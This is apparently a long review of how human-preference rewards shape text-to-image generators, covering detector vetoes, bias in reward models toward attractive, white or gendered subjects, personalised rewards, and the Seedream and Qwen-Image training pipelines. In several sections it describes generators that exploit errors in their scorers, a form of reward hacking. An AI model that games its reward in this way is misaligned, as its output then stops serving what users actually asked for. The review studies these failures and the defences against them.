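The detectors don't add to the reward. They can only veto the preference reward, according to the formula

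new z = z − v · max(z, 0)

where z is the rescaled preference score and v is 1 if an active detector finds a hack and 0 if not. Suppose two images both contain garbled text, so v is 1:

- With a score of +1.2, max(z, 0) is 1.2, and the new score is 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.
- With a score of −0.5, max(z, 0) is 0, and the new score stays at −0.5.

If the detectors find nothing, both scores stay as they are. A hack therefore can't earn any preference reward, but there is no extra reward for avoiding one.

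Adding the detectors' verdicts as another reward, instead of using them as a veto, would let the generator raise its reward just by satisfying the detectors. Suppose 80% of the images in a batch pass. On the common scale, a pass is then worth +0.5 and a failure −2. An attractive image with garbled text gets 1.2 − 2 = −0.8, and a dull image without text gets −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, so training favours the dull image. With the veto, the attractive image gets 0 and the dull image gets −0.5, because passing adds nothing to its score.

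For the final version, the researchers averaged the weight changes of two generators, one trained with the veto and one without detectors. This takes no further training. The two had different weaknesses. One clearly lost to the original FLUX.2-dev on 204 of 1,000 prompts and the other on 234, but both clearly lost on only 92.

The table shows how often two VLM judges preferred each version to the original FLUX.2-dev. Except in the first two rows, the preference reward is the Arena reward model:

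| Rewards used in training | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT's published mix of five older rewards | 29.0% | 39.6% |
| Checklist only | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| Preference only | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Preference and checklist | 58.9% | 55.7% |
| Preference, checklist and constraints on every prompt | 60.5% | 55.6% |
| Preference, checklist and constraints on strict prompts | 64.2% | 56.1% |
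| The same, with detectors as an added reward | 52.6% | 47.3% |
| The same, with detectors as a veto | 63.5% | 56.7% |
| Full recipe (average of two versions) | 66.0% | 57.2% |

Combining preference with the checklist made the clearest difference, since each reward alone did about as well as the original or worse. Using the detectors as a veto scored 63.5%, far better than the 52.6% from adding their verdicts. But this was effectively equal to the 64.2% scored without detectors, because the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. The veto helped mainly by producing a generator with different strengths, which then improved the average. Averaging two saved versions from the same run reached only 64.4%.

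All these figures may be slightly too high, because each row shows the best of five saved versions, chosen using the same 1,000 prompts. On 791 prompts from another source, the full recipe won 60.1% of the time and the preference reward alone won 52.7%.

### Live votes and more data

The researchers also entered their generators in the Arena leaderboard's blind votes. FLUX.2-dev's Elo rating rose from 1,133 to 1,202. The margins of error are 14 and 13 points, so the improvement is unlikely to be chance. A 69-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of about 60%, which is closer to GPT-5.4's 57.2% than to Gemini's 66.0%. The version without detectors or averaging had already reached 1,190.

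These votes are much better evidence than another automated score, but the reward model learned from earlier votes on the same site, so training may have fitted the generator to the tastes of that site's visitors. All six researchers are also affiliated with the company that runs the site.

More votes made the reward model more useful. Ban and colleagues saved it at several points in its training and trained a generator with each version, using the checklist and the constraints for strict prompts but no detectors:

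| Pairs the reward model had seen | Win rate over FLUX.2-dev |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 53.7% |
| 100,000 | 60.7% |
| 500,000 | 61.1% |
| All, about 5.6 million | 64.2% |

The first 100,000 pairs brought two-thirds of the improvement from the first row to the last, which is encouraging for developers without a popular voting site. With the public PickScore model instead of the Arena model, the full recipe still won 62.6% of the time, and 61.5% when it used only the 1,000 training prompts that the researchers are releasing.

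The researchers tested only one other generator, Ideogram 4. Training it on the Arena preference reward alone made it much worse, with a win rate of 26.6% against the original. Training also damaged the model's lettering, so they added a reward for legible text. With that addition, the combination of preference, checklist and constraints reached a win rate of 55.3%. The model's Elo rating rose from 1,204 to about 1,224, the highest of any open model on the leaderboard in early September 2026. The researchers found no clear hacks in this version, so they didn't use detectors.

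Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could disappear with another random seed. Nobody reviewed the checklist questions by hand. The detectors cover only the two hacks that people had already found in failed images, so people would need to inspect images again for a new generator or reward model.

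## How feedback changes the people and styles depicted

Training can change who appears in generated images, but this is harder to notice than garbled text or a misplaced object because it shows only across many images. Facial attractiveness is a useful example because researchers have traced it from the raters to the finished images.

### Attractive faces, from the rater to the image

In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) had 47 people rank faces, four at a time. They told participants that AI had made all the faces, although half were real photographs. Some participants ranked the faces by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Everyone then rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

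The real photographs make it possible to separate attractiveness from quality because they are all about equally realistic. People judging only quality should have no reason to place the prettier face higher, but participants tended to do so whether the instructions mentioned quality or aesthetics. If attractiveness and placement were unrelated, results this strong would occur by chance less than 0.2% of the time with the quality wording and less than 0.1% with the aesthetic wording.

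The link was stronger with the aesthetic wording (p = 0.028), so asking about quality seems to reduce the bias without removing it. These p-values don't measure the size of the bias. Participants also rated attractiveness after ranking the faces, so some may have given higher ratings to faces they had just ranked first.

To test how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues turned the rankings into votes and simulated 10,000 Elo contests between real and generated faces. In one version, they chose less attractive real faces (average rating 34) and more attractive generated ones (68). The generated faces finished 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning 67% of votes. In the reverse version, the real faces were more attractive (64 against 54) and led by only 12 points.

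The gap in attractiveness was more than three times as large in the first version as in the second, so the two aren't exact opposites. The researchers also picked the faces using ratings that participants gave after ranking them, which would inflate the lead if the rankings influenced the ratings. They present the simulation as evidence that a leaderboard could reward prettier faces, but make no claim about how much any real leaderboard does.

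Reward models learn from votes like these. To test them, the researchers used software to strengthen or weaken one attribute at a time, such as pale skin or bushy eyebrows, in 100 face photographs. Varying 40 attributes at four strengths each produced 16,000 images. Attractiveness correlated more strongly with the score than any other attribute did for four of the five preference models: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For the fifth, ImageReward, it ranked fourth, at 0.30. Attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for plain CLIP, the starting point for several of these models, so preference training probably introduced the link.

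ImageReward's lower figure is consistent with the effect of wording, because its instructions to raters put little weight on personal taste. Its different backbone may also contribute to the lower figure.

The editing software may have changed more than attractiveness. Real photographs avoid this problem, and on two collections of them HPSv3's scores had a correlation of 0.35 with people's judgments of attractiveness, a modest correlation that accounts for about 12% of the variation in the scores. But a generator in training can change faces in whichever direction raises the score, so even a modest correlation can produce a large shift.

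Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2.1 and a small face generator on PickScore. Both generators then produced faces that were younger and more often female. The faces also scored higher on average for attractiveness, which a separate network rated from 0 to 1. Training on PickScore also turned many of the non-White faces into White ones.

They also tried ReNO, a method that leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts each image's starting noise to raise its score. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α made images with an average predicted attractiveness of 0.15. After 20 steps of adjusting the noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score, the average was 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score is meant to depend partly on how well an image matches its prompt, but it rose from 0.284 to 0.348 as the images moved away from what the prompt asked for. With SDXL-Turbo,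 average predicted attractiveness rose less, from 0.49 to 0.69.

The researchers' remedy is to correct the score after the reward model has computed it:

corrected score = S + β₀ · A + β₁

Here S is the original score and A is the predicted attractiveness. The constants β₀ and β₁ are set so that the corrected score contains as little information as possible about attractiveness while staying close to the original. Suppose β₀ is −1, an attractive face (A = 0.9) scores 11.0, and a plain one (A = 0.2) scores 10.5. Without β₁, which is the same for both, the corrected scores are 10.1 and 10.3, so the plain face now ranks higher.

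After Mannering and colleagues fitted the correction's constants on 1,000 images from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score on another 9,000 fell from 0.33 to 0.09. That is encouraging for ranking images, but they didn't train a generator on the corrected score. A generator trained that way might learn to exploit errors in the attractiveness predictor. Developers would also have to switch the correction off for prompts that ask for an attractive or unattractive face.

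### Sexualised women and vanishing Black subjects

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used ReNO to examine sexualisation and race. To study sexualisation, they used prompts for full-body photos of men and women in everyday situations, such as riding a bike or eating a pizza. A classifier sorted each image into one of four levels, from neutral to highly unsuitable for work, and the researchers counted all images above neutral.

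Raising PickScore increased the share of such images by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, averaged over three generators. The increase in exposed skin was also 2.3 times as large for women. This may be partly because Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, still contained sexual images. If a service blocked the resulting images, ordinary requests for pictures of women would fail more often than requests for pictures of men.

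The test on race needed images of people from different groups, generated from prompts that mention no group. Abdel Magid and colleagues searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, a Black female doctor when the prompt named only a doctor. They then adjusted this noise to raise a reward score. Before and after this adjustment, they classified the person in the image by comparing it with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender, and choosing the most similar group.

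With either HPS or ImageReward, more than 80% of the images of Black subjects ended up classified as White. Across all non-White subjects, the share was 89% with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Images of White subjects were nearly always still classified as White.

This change could come from the generators rather than the scores. Generators tend to draw certain groups by default, and the researchers had to search for noise that gave a different result, so almost any change to that noise might bring back the default. But two further tests suggest that the scores contribute. When the researchers adjusted the noise to lower the score, non-White subjects mostly stayed non-White. When they scored existing sets of images that differed mainly in the person's race and gender, HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even for prompts with words such as "dishonest".

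The scores also followed stereotypes about work. Male faces tended to score higher for occupations that employ mostly men in the United States, and female faces for those that employ mostly women. But male faces also scored higher for many occupations in which women are the majority.

It's unclear how far these results apply to current generators, because Abdel Magid and colleagues didn't retrain any. They used SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a fast version of PixArt-α, older generators that make an image in a single step, so the starting noise controls the whole image at once. ReNO also had 100 attempts to improve each image. Retraining instead changes weights that all prompts share, and developers usually limit that change with a KL penalty or several rewards. The experiment shows the direction in which each score changes the images, but not how much retraining would change them.

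### What happens when developers retrain the generator

Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) did retrain a generator in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, although it made videos rather than single images. They retrained it with image reward models, including PickScore and two versions of HPSv2, so the results are relevant to the same scorers.

They first looked for gender preferences in the raters' choices. When one image in a pair showed a man and the other a woman, HPDv2's raters more often chose the image of the man for 18 of 26 activities. Pick-a-Pic's users more often chose the image of the woman for 11 of 18 activities, which is close to chance.

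The researchers then measured how much each reward model favored men or women by having it score images of both against a prompt that said only "person". Next, they trained copies of the video generator on these reward models and counted the men and women in the videos. They also built two reward models of their own from nearly three million pairs of images. Each pair showed a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. They trained one model to score the man higher in every pair, and the other to score the woman higher.

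| Reward model used in training | Its lean, in standard deviations | Men in the videos |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 towards men | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.10 towards women | 61% |
| PickScore | 0.12 towards women | 69% |
| Trained to prefer men | 1.53 towards men | 98% |
| Trained to prefer women | 0.74 towards women | 65% |

The last two rows are the best evidence that preferences in the data cause changes in the output. Their training pairs differed only in which gender was labelled the winner, and reversing the labels reversed the shift. However, the strength of a reward model's preference does not reliably predict how much the output changes. HPSv2.1 preferred women only slightly but shifted the videos further than the model trained always to prefer them.

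The table also shows that a biased reward can make the output more balanced. The original generator drew men 90% of the time, so a reward that favoured women brought the share of men closer to half. Cai and colleagues suggest using biased rewards deliberately for this purpose.

Ethnicity changed much less. Before training, two videos of the same activity had a 14% chance of showing people from different ethnic groups. The chance was 13% after training on HPSv2.0, 10% with HPSv2.1 and 15% with PickScore. Most of the people were already White before training, so there was little variety to lose.

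The direction of the bias depends on the reward model. Mannering and colleagues also found that when they raised HPSv2.1 scores, 61 of the 64 faces whose apparent gender changed went from male to female. Raising ImageReward scores had the opposite effect in Abdel Magid and colleagues' tests, turning more than 39% of the women into men. A developer therefore can't assume that a finding about one reward model holds for another, or even for a different version of the same one.

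### Requests for ugly, blurred or bleak images

Styles can shift in the same way as faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested what happens when a user deliberately asks for qualities that most people would rate as bad, such as blur, poor lighting or a bleak mood. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary photo captions to include two to four such qualities. Each generator made one image from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

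The researchers then had reward models score both images against the rewritten caption. A VLM, whose judgments agreed well with people's, had already picked the image that fit the caption better. Plain CLIP scored that image higher 91% of the time, PickScore 85%, ImageReward 76% and HPSv2.1 57%. HPSv3 did so only 38% of the time, although it predicts ordinary preferences better than the other four.

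The right answer was nearly always the image with the requested flaws, so this test mostly measures whether a scorer will rank such an image first. A scorer that favored blurry images regardless of the caption would also do well. Still, CLIP's result shows that the captions weren't too hard to understand.

In a second test, Guo and colleagues generated happy faces and changed only the emotion, to anger, fear or sadness. When the prompt described the new emotion, HPSv3 scored the edited face higher than the happy one in 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, which has no preference training, did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases.

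Generated images might have unintended faults, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 2,928 real photographs from professional photography websites. The photographers had used blur, grain or extreme exposure on purpose. For each photograph, a language model wrote one caption that mentioned the effect and one that described only the content. A generator made a clean image from the second caption, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the generated image against the first caption.

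HPSv3 scored the clean image 5.90 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for the look of damaged or aged film. Some of the gap may have other causes, because an old photograph and a new generated image differ in more than the effect. But the clean image was generated from a caption that left out what the user wanted, so a score based on the user's request should have ranked it second.

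HPSv3 also gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.86, which would have placed them tenth of 12 on its leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23.

Generators trained on such scores can show the same tendencies. One example is DanceFlux, a version of FLUX.1-dev trained on HPSv2.1 and CLIP. In about 64% of cases, the image it made from the rewritten caption fit that caption no better than the image it made from the original caption. On a scale from 0 to 1, its images matched requests for angry faces at 0.27, compared with 0.51 for FLUX.1-dev, but it scored higher on happy faces (0.61 against 0.50).

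Not every trained generator got worse at following these requests. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium showed no statistically detectable change in how often it followed them after training on PickScore. A generator can also make attractive images by default and still make ugly ones on request. Google's Nano Banana, which Guo and colleagues included for comparison, made conventionally attractive images from the original captions and drastically different ones from the rewritten captions. Its HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points from the first set to the second, compared with 1.1 for DanceFlux.

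### Whether the scores reflect what most users want

A developer could reply that a reward model is supposed to reflect common taste, and that most people like attractive faces and clean photographs. Whether this is a good answer depends on what the user asked for. It helps to split the score again into the image's general appeal, a, and its fit with the prompt, m.

A pretty face and a plain one fit the prompt "a photo of a face" equally well, so the pretty face scores higher because of its appeal, and training makes pretty faces the default. The plain face is a better fit for "a photo of an unattractive face". But if it gains 2 points for fit and loses 3 for appeal, the pretty face still scores one point higher, and training pushes the model to produce it despite the request.

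The reply is partly convincing for defaults, because the generator has to draw some kind of face and common taste is a reasonable guide. Training on visitors' votes raised FLUX.2-dev's rating by 69 points in later blind votes on the same site, so such training can give people more of what they choose. A user who wants something else can say so in the prompt.

That option disappears when the generator overrides the request. Most people's preferences are then irrelevant, because this user has already said what they want. Guo and colleagues make the same distinction, accepting common taste as a default but arguing that a tool should carry out an explicit request. The sexualised images are hard to defend on either ground, because the prompts didn't ask for them and nobody showed that the users would want them.

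Even for defaults, raters may not represent users. According to Guo and colleagues, 89% of HPSv3's annotators were aged 18 to 40. Its developers also dropped pairs that people disagreed on, which hides less common tastes. Some votes don't reflect a considered taste. For example, people told to judge quality favoured attractive faces.

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, tested more directly whether people like the images that such scores favour. A language model rewrote a prompt in 20 ways, FLUX.2-dev made an image from each, and the version with the highest score became the starting point for the next round, for up to five rounds. The researchers did this with HPSv3, with a quality scorer called Q-Align, and with their own scorer, which predicts the taste of a particular person. Participants then compared the images without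 knowing how they had been made:

| Images chosen to raise | Elo rating | Expected win rate against the original |
|---|---|---|
| The viewer's own predicted taste | 1,065 | 57% |
| Another participant's predicted taste | 1,038 | 53% |
| Nothing (original prompt) | 1,016 | – |
| HPSv3 | 959 | 42% |
| Q-Align | 922 | 37% |

People liked the images chosen with HPSv3 less than those from the unmodified prompt. HPSv3 still has some use as a measure of common taste. On ordinary images from the same project, it correctly predicted which of two had the higher average rating 68% of the time, as often as the new scorer. But when the search pushed HPSv3's score up, the images became oversaturated and generic, as in other cases of reward hacking.

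The study covered 18 prompts and six people whose ratings had helped train the new scorer, so its results are weak evidence about users in general. It also changed the prompts rather than the generator.

### Rewards for one person's taste

Personalisation accounts for just over half of the new scorer's lead over the original images in that table. Images chosen for somebody else's taste beat the originals by 22 points. Images matched to the viewer's own taste scored another 27 points higher, so they would be expected to win 54% of comparisons with images chosen for somebody else. Better data may explain much of the first 22 points, because the scorer learned from 70,000 ratings of about 5,000 recent images, with 15 people rating each image.

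Individual taste matters most where people disagree. If 60 users prefer a vivid image and 40 a muted one, a single score can satisfy at most 60 of them. A shared score is right exactly half the time on pairs where two users made opposite choices. Maerten and colleagues' scorer was right 61% of the time for people in its training data and 55% for new ones, so it still missed most of the differences in taste.

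*Personalize at Test Time* sets out a simple way to build a personal reward. A shared network gives each image 50 scores, which summarise about 500 visual attributes such as art style, colour palette and mood. The reward for user u is a weighted sum of these scores:

r_u(x, c) = λ₁ · s₁(x, c) + λ₂ · s₂(x, c) + … + λ₅₀ · s₅₀(x, c)

Each user has their own weights λ, which are fitted to their past choices using the Bradley–Terry loss. In an example with only two scores, realism and colour, image A scores 2 and 0, and image B scores 1 and 2. For a user with weights of 1 and 0.2, the rewards are 2 for A and 1.4 for B, so the predicted chance of choosing A is 65%. For a user with weights of 0.5 and 1, the rewards are 1 and 2.5, and the chance is 18%.

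A dozen choices from one user are too few to estimate 50 separate weights. The method therefore splits each weight into a part that all users share and a personal part, and it penalizes large personal parts. A new user's weights start close to the average and move away from it as the user makes more choices.

For 631 Pick-a-Pic users, personal weights predicted 77.1% of held-out choices, compared with 69.5% for a single set of weights. Even users with only 11 to 20 choices benefited. These figures may be somewhat inflated because winning images recur in Pick-a-Pic's consecutive pairs, so the same image could appear in both the fitting and test data.

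The researchers then used each personal reward to adjust the starting noise of Stable Diffusion 3.5, without retraining it. The users never saw the resulting images. GPT-5.5 judged them instead, using a profile of each user's recorded choices, and preferred the personalised image to the ordinary one 63.0% of the time. When the researchers instead added a written description of the user's taste to the prompt, the figure was 55.7%. General scores such as PickScore hardly changed, so the images seem to have become more personal rather than better overall.

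*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes another approach, in which a model infers a user's criteria from a few earlier choices, then uses them to judge new images and gives written reasons.

A personal reward can still override a request. If someone who has always picked polished photographs asks for a blurred one, their reward will still favour polish unless matching the prompt counts for enough. A personal reward can also preserve the biases of shared rewards, because it will learn to favour young, attractive faces if the user keeps choosing them. *Personalize at Test Time* warns of this, and also warns that a person's choices, and the weights computed from them, may reveal sensitive information about that person, which is less of a problem with shared rewards.

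## How developers combine the parts and test the result

Developers usually apply several of these methods in turn to a commercial generator, and they have to choose the order, the rewards and when to stop. ByteDance and Alibaba have each published enough detail about one generator for readers to follow most of the process.

### Seedream 2.0, from data to repeated feedback

ByteDance added Seedream 2.0 to its apps Doubao and Dreamina in early December 2024. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), by the company's Seed Vision Team, describes a training collection with four parts. One holds especially clear and informative images. Another keeps the natural mix of subjects but includes fewer images from sources that supply too many. A third adds knowledge the generator would otherwise lack, much of it about Chinese food, clothing, buildings and customs. According to ByteDance Seed's *Doubao Text-to-Image Technical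 Report Released!* (2025), the team worked from a list of more than 30,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs. The last part targets known weaknesses, such as actions and impossible scenes ("a man with a balloon for a neck").

After pre-training, the team continued training the generator on better-looking images. The team mixed millions of hand-picked images with pre-training images chosen by automated quality scorers, to keep the generator from overfitting the hand-picked ones. It then fine-tuned the generator on a small set of artistic images and some generated images labelled as negative examples. Fine-tuning made the output more beautiful but less faithful to the prompt, so the team changed how often it sampled different images to limit the drop in faithfulness.

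For preference training, ByteDance built three reward models on a version of CLIP that handles Chinese and English. They score prompt match, aesthetics and rendered text, and the third is active only for prompts that ask for text. The team updated the generator with the gradient of these scores, much as ReFL does, and repeated the process in rounds:

1. Train the generator with the current reward models.
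2. Have people compare images from the improved generator.
3. Train a new reward model on these comparisons, which include the generator's latest faults.
4. Train the generator again with the new reward model.

Repeated rounds help because a reward model becomes less reliable as the generator's images move away from those the reward model was trained on. If the first round teaches the generator to give skin a plastic sheen, annotators can mark those images down, and the next reward model can learn to penalise the sheen. Each round needs new human judgments. ByteDance doesn't report how many rounds it ran or what each one added. It shows all the reward scores rising steadily during training, but they would also rise if the generator were exploiting the reward models.

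A language model first rewrites the user's prompt in more detail, which ByteDance credits with a 30% improvement in aesthetics and 5% in prompt match. After the generator makes the image, another model enlarges it from 512 to 1,024 pixels and repairs small faults, for example in faces, before the user sees it. These two models have their own feedback training, so a test of the finished product measures all three models together.

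### Three rewards in Qwen-Image-2.0-RL

Alibaba's *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* covers the reinforcement learning that follows pre-training and fine-tuning. Each of its main reward models is a VLM that grades an image from 1 to 5. The image's score is the average of the five possible grades, weighted by the probability the VLM gives each one. With probabilities of 0.3 for a 3, 0.6 for a 4 and 0.1 for a 5, the score is 3.8. Two images whose most likely grade is 4 can therefore get different scores.

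The prompt-match reward checks objects and their number first, then attributes, positions and actions. An image that fails the first check gets a low score whatever its other merits. The aesthetic reward covers composition, light and texture. A separate portrait reward covers skin, hair, body proportions, the number of fingers and facial attractiveness. Attractiveness is a stated aim here, whereas other researchers have found a tendency towards attractive faces as a side effect of preference scores.

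The developers combine the rewards by calculating an advantage for each one, as DanceGRPO does, and taking a weighted sum of the advantages. Suppose an image is one standard deviation above average for prompt match and half a standard deviation below average for aesthetics. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, its combined advantage is 0.6 − 0.2, or 0.4. The developers give more weight to the portrait reward for portrait prompts, and more to prompt match for prompts that ask for lettering.

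Before training, the developers had the base model make several images for each candidate prompt and kept only prompts with a large enough gap between the best and worst scores. If every image for a prompt scores between 3.9 and 4.0, the differences are probably mostly noise.

They also had to choose which denoising steps to train. Training on all 40 steps led to reward hacking within a few iterations, so they used a subset, mainly the noisier steps that set the layout. This agrees with the earlier evidence against training heavily on late steps.

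When the developers used classifier-free guidance both to make the images and to compute the updates, the images eventually collapsed. When they used it for neither, the rewards kept rising, but the generator forgot artistic styles and what well-known people look like. Using guidance only to make the images avoided both failures. The evidence for this is a set of example images, but the second failure is a useful warning, because developers who looked only at the reward scores would have thought training was going well.

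### Merging two specialised models

Alibaba's Qwen developers trained one copy of the model to generate images from text and another to edit existing images. The editing rewards measure whether the model followed the instruction and kept people's faces recognisable. Training a copy for one task can make it worse at the other, and the developers wanted a single model for both.

They merged the copies with on-policy distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the two specialised "teachers":

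1. Start the student as a copy of the base model.
2. Have it generate or edit an image, and store every intermediate image.
3. Show each intermediate image to the teacher for that task, which predicts the direction from image to noise.
4. Adjust the student to make its own predictions more like the teacher's.

The loss adds up the squared differences along the student's path:

‖v_student(x₁) − v_teacher(x₁)‖² + ‖v_student(x₂) − v_teacher(x₂)‖² + …

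where x₁, x₂ and so on are the intermediate images. If the student predicts −1.0 for a pixel and the teacher −1.2, that pixel adds 0.04. This stage needs no reward models, and the student gets a target for every value at every step, where reinforcement learning would give it one score per image.

"On-policy" means that the student generates its own training images. A student trained only on a teacher's intermediate images would not learn to correct its own errors. The teachers use guidance and the student doesn't, so the student learns to make the guided prediction in one run of the network instead of two.

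The developers justify the loss with an upper limit on the distance between the student's images and the teacher's:

distance ≤ √(average squared difference in predictions) · e^L

L measures how much the teacher's prediction can change when its input changes slightly. If the predictions match everywhere, the two models produce the same distribution of images. If they don't match exactly, the limit may be of little use, because the second factor is about 22,000 when L = 10.

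The developers also tried the simpler option of training one model on both tasks with all the rewards at once. They report that the merged model was better, with sharper details and more recognisable faces. They support the comparison with example images but give no votes or benchmark scores for the jointly trained model. They also give no separate scores for the teachers, so it is unclear how much quality was lost in the merger.

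### What the reported gains amount to

The final model scored 57.84 on Qwen-Image-Bench, 2.61 points more than before reinforcement learning:

| Category | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | +2.10 |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | +1.57 |
| Prompt match | 57.64 | 59.28 | +1.64 |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | +4.29 |
| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | +6.72 |
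| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | +2.61 |

(Not every prompt tests all five categories, so the overall figure isn't their simple average.)

The benchmark in *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has 1,000 prompts, half short and half long, in Chinese and English. Language models drafted the prompts, and professional artists discarded or rewrote the weak ones. A judge model grades each image on up to 56 criteria. A fail counts as 0, a pass as 60 and an excellent result as 100. A gain of 2.61 points is roughly equivalent to changing one grade in every 23 from a fail to a pass.

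The judge was trained on more than 130,000 images graded by 80 art-school graduates, who didn't know which generator had made each image. Its ranking of 18 generators on Chinese prompts correlates at 0.92 with that of senior experts. But those generators' scores span 16.5 points, so the correlation doesn't show that the judge can reliably detect a difference of 2.61 points. The judge is also a fine-tuned Qwen model, as are most of the reward models, and several researchers worked on both projects. The published scores exactly match the benchmark's Chinese-prompt results for Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, so they seem to cover only Chinese prompts.

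Votes from a public arena are better evidence. The model's Elo rating there rose 78 points, from 1,115 to 1,193, which predicts that the new version would win 61% of votes against the old one. Its rating for editing rose 93 points, from 1,256 to 1,349. The 78-point gain is close to the 69 points FLUX.2-dev gained in Ban and colleagues' live test.

Ratings from different reports are harder to compare. The earlier *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* lists the model at 1,168 points on LMArena in April 2026, between the later report's two figures. That rating may be for another version of the model, or the competing models may have changed.

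### Designing the final human comparison

The result of a human comparison depends first on the prompts. For Seedream 2.0, ByteDance took 240 prompts from public benchmarks and its own writers, and matched the mix of subjects to surveys of what users want. Volunteers then chose between images from two models, casting more than 500,000 votes, an average of over 30,000 per model.

With 30,000 votes, chance alone would usually move a win rate by no more than 0.6 percentage points. But the votes cover only 240 prompts, at about 125 votes each, and collecting more votes on them makes the result more precise only for those prompts. In the extreme case where everyone agrees on the winner for each prompt, there are only 240 independent results, and the margin is about six points. Developers may therefore gain more from adding prompts than from collecting more votes on existing ones.

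Developers also have to keep the test prompts out of training. *Wan-Image* (2026), a report by another Alibaba team on the model Wan2.7-Image, describes a similar precaution at an earlier stage. The team used different prompts for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning so that the generator couldn't get high rewards by reproducing images it had memorised.

Voters shouldn't know which model made which image, because they may favour a name they like. Randomly swapping the left and right images also keeps voters who habitually choose one side from giving either model an advantage. Another advantage of a public leaderboard is that the developer doesn't choose the prompts. *Seedream 3.0 Technical Report* (2025), on ByteDance's next model, reports that the model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with a rating of 1,158 after 17,000 appearances.

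Ties need a rule too. An Elo rating can count any tie as half a win, but the Wan team uses this formula for text-to-image generation and general editing:

win score = (wins + 0.5 × both good) / total comparisons

This implies that two bad images earn nothing for either model. The difference matters most for hard prompts, as two invented tests with 100 comparisons each show:

| | Wins | Losses | Both good | Both bad | Win score | Rival's win score | Score if every tie counts half |
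|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 40% | 55% |
| Hard prompts | 25 | 10 | 5 | 60 | 27.5% | 12.5% | 57.5% |

On the hard prompts, the model wins far more often than it loses but scores only 27.5%, so a win score below 50% doesn't mean that the rival is better. Unlike an ordinary win rate, the formula shows when neither model is good enough to use. Readers need all four counts to tell whether a low score reflects a better rival or two models that aren't good enough.

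By this measure, Wan2.7-Image beat Seedream 5.0 Lite and GPT Image 1.5 overall but trailed Google's Nano Banana Pro. The team doesn't report how many prompts and raters it used or whether the raters knew which model produced each image, so it's hard to judge how reliable the result is. The team reports that reinforcement learning raised the win score by 15% to 50%, depending on the task.

### Why the final judge should be new

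Suppose training raises a reward by 10 points, of which 4 come from better images and 6 from exploiting the scorer's errors. A judge with unrelated errors would measure a gain of about 4 points, and a judge that shares half of the scorer's errors would measure about 7. The final judge therefore needs to have different errors from the scorer used in training, and a scorer with a different name or a newer version may still have the same ones.

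Using several automated judges may not solve the problem either. Hong and colleagues found that common rewards fail to detect broken structure. If all the judges have this flaw, their scores can all rise while the anatomy in the generated images gets worse.

The Wan team had a related problem when choosing a reward model. It tested its reward models on human choices it had set aside, as developers usually do, but the models that predicted these choices well did not reliably improve the generator. The team calls this "preference overfitting" and built a separate test from more varied sources.

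Li and colleagues criticise another benchmark, UniGenBench++, for using Gemini 2.5 both to evaluate images and to label the training data for its reward model. Any bias in Gemini then affects both the evaluations and the labels. Their own judge learned from people, which avoids this problem, but they also recommend using it to improve generators. A developer who does so will need a different judge for the final test.

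### What people notice that scores miss

ByteDance tested Seedream 2.0 with both people and automated scorers, and the scorers often disagreed. Of six generators, Midjourney v6.1 came last on HPSv2 and first on MPS, although both scorers are supposed to predict human preference. On how well images matched the prompt, VQAScore and human experts ranked Ideogram 2.0 first and Seedream second, while EvalMuse, another automated test, ranked Seedream first and Ideogram third. A developer who used only one scorer could have picked the one that ranked its own model highest.

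Software that only reads the characters in an image can't detect whether the text fits the rest of the picture. ByteDance measured how many characters were correct, and also had people judge whether each image was usable, including whether the text matched the picture around it. A competing model, MiracleVision 5.0, had a character accuracy of 65% in Chinese, but its lettering often looked detached from the background, which made many images unusable.

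People also weigh all of an image's qualities at once. On English prompts, experts ranked Seedream first for structure but second for both prompt match and aesthetics. The public still ranked it first overall, a result that none of the three expert rankings could have shown on its own.

Votes between two images can't reveal a fault that every model shares. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the best of the 18 generators scored only 20.9 for anatomy, where the pass mark is 60. Votes can also favour attractive faces, as the rankings of real photographs showed. A useful final test therefore includes some absolute grades from trained people as well as public votes.

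### What closed developers disclose

OpenAI and Google publish much less about how feedback changes their image models. In the card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI describes the training data in general terms, as a diverse collection that includes public information and material from partners. The card for Images 2.0 gives more detail on safety, including how often OpenAI's checks stop unsafe images. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card for Images 2.6, which covers capabilities, safety tests, safeguards and how OpenAI marks images' origin.

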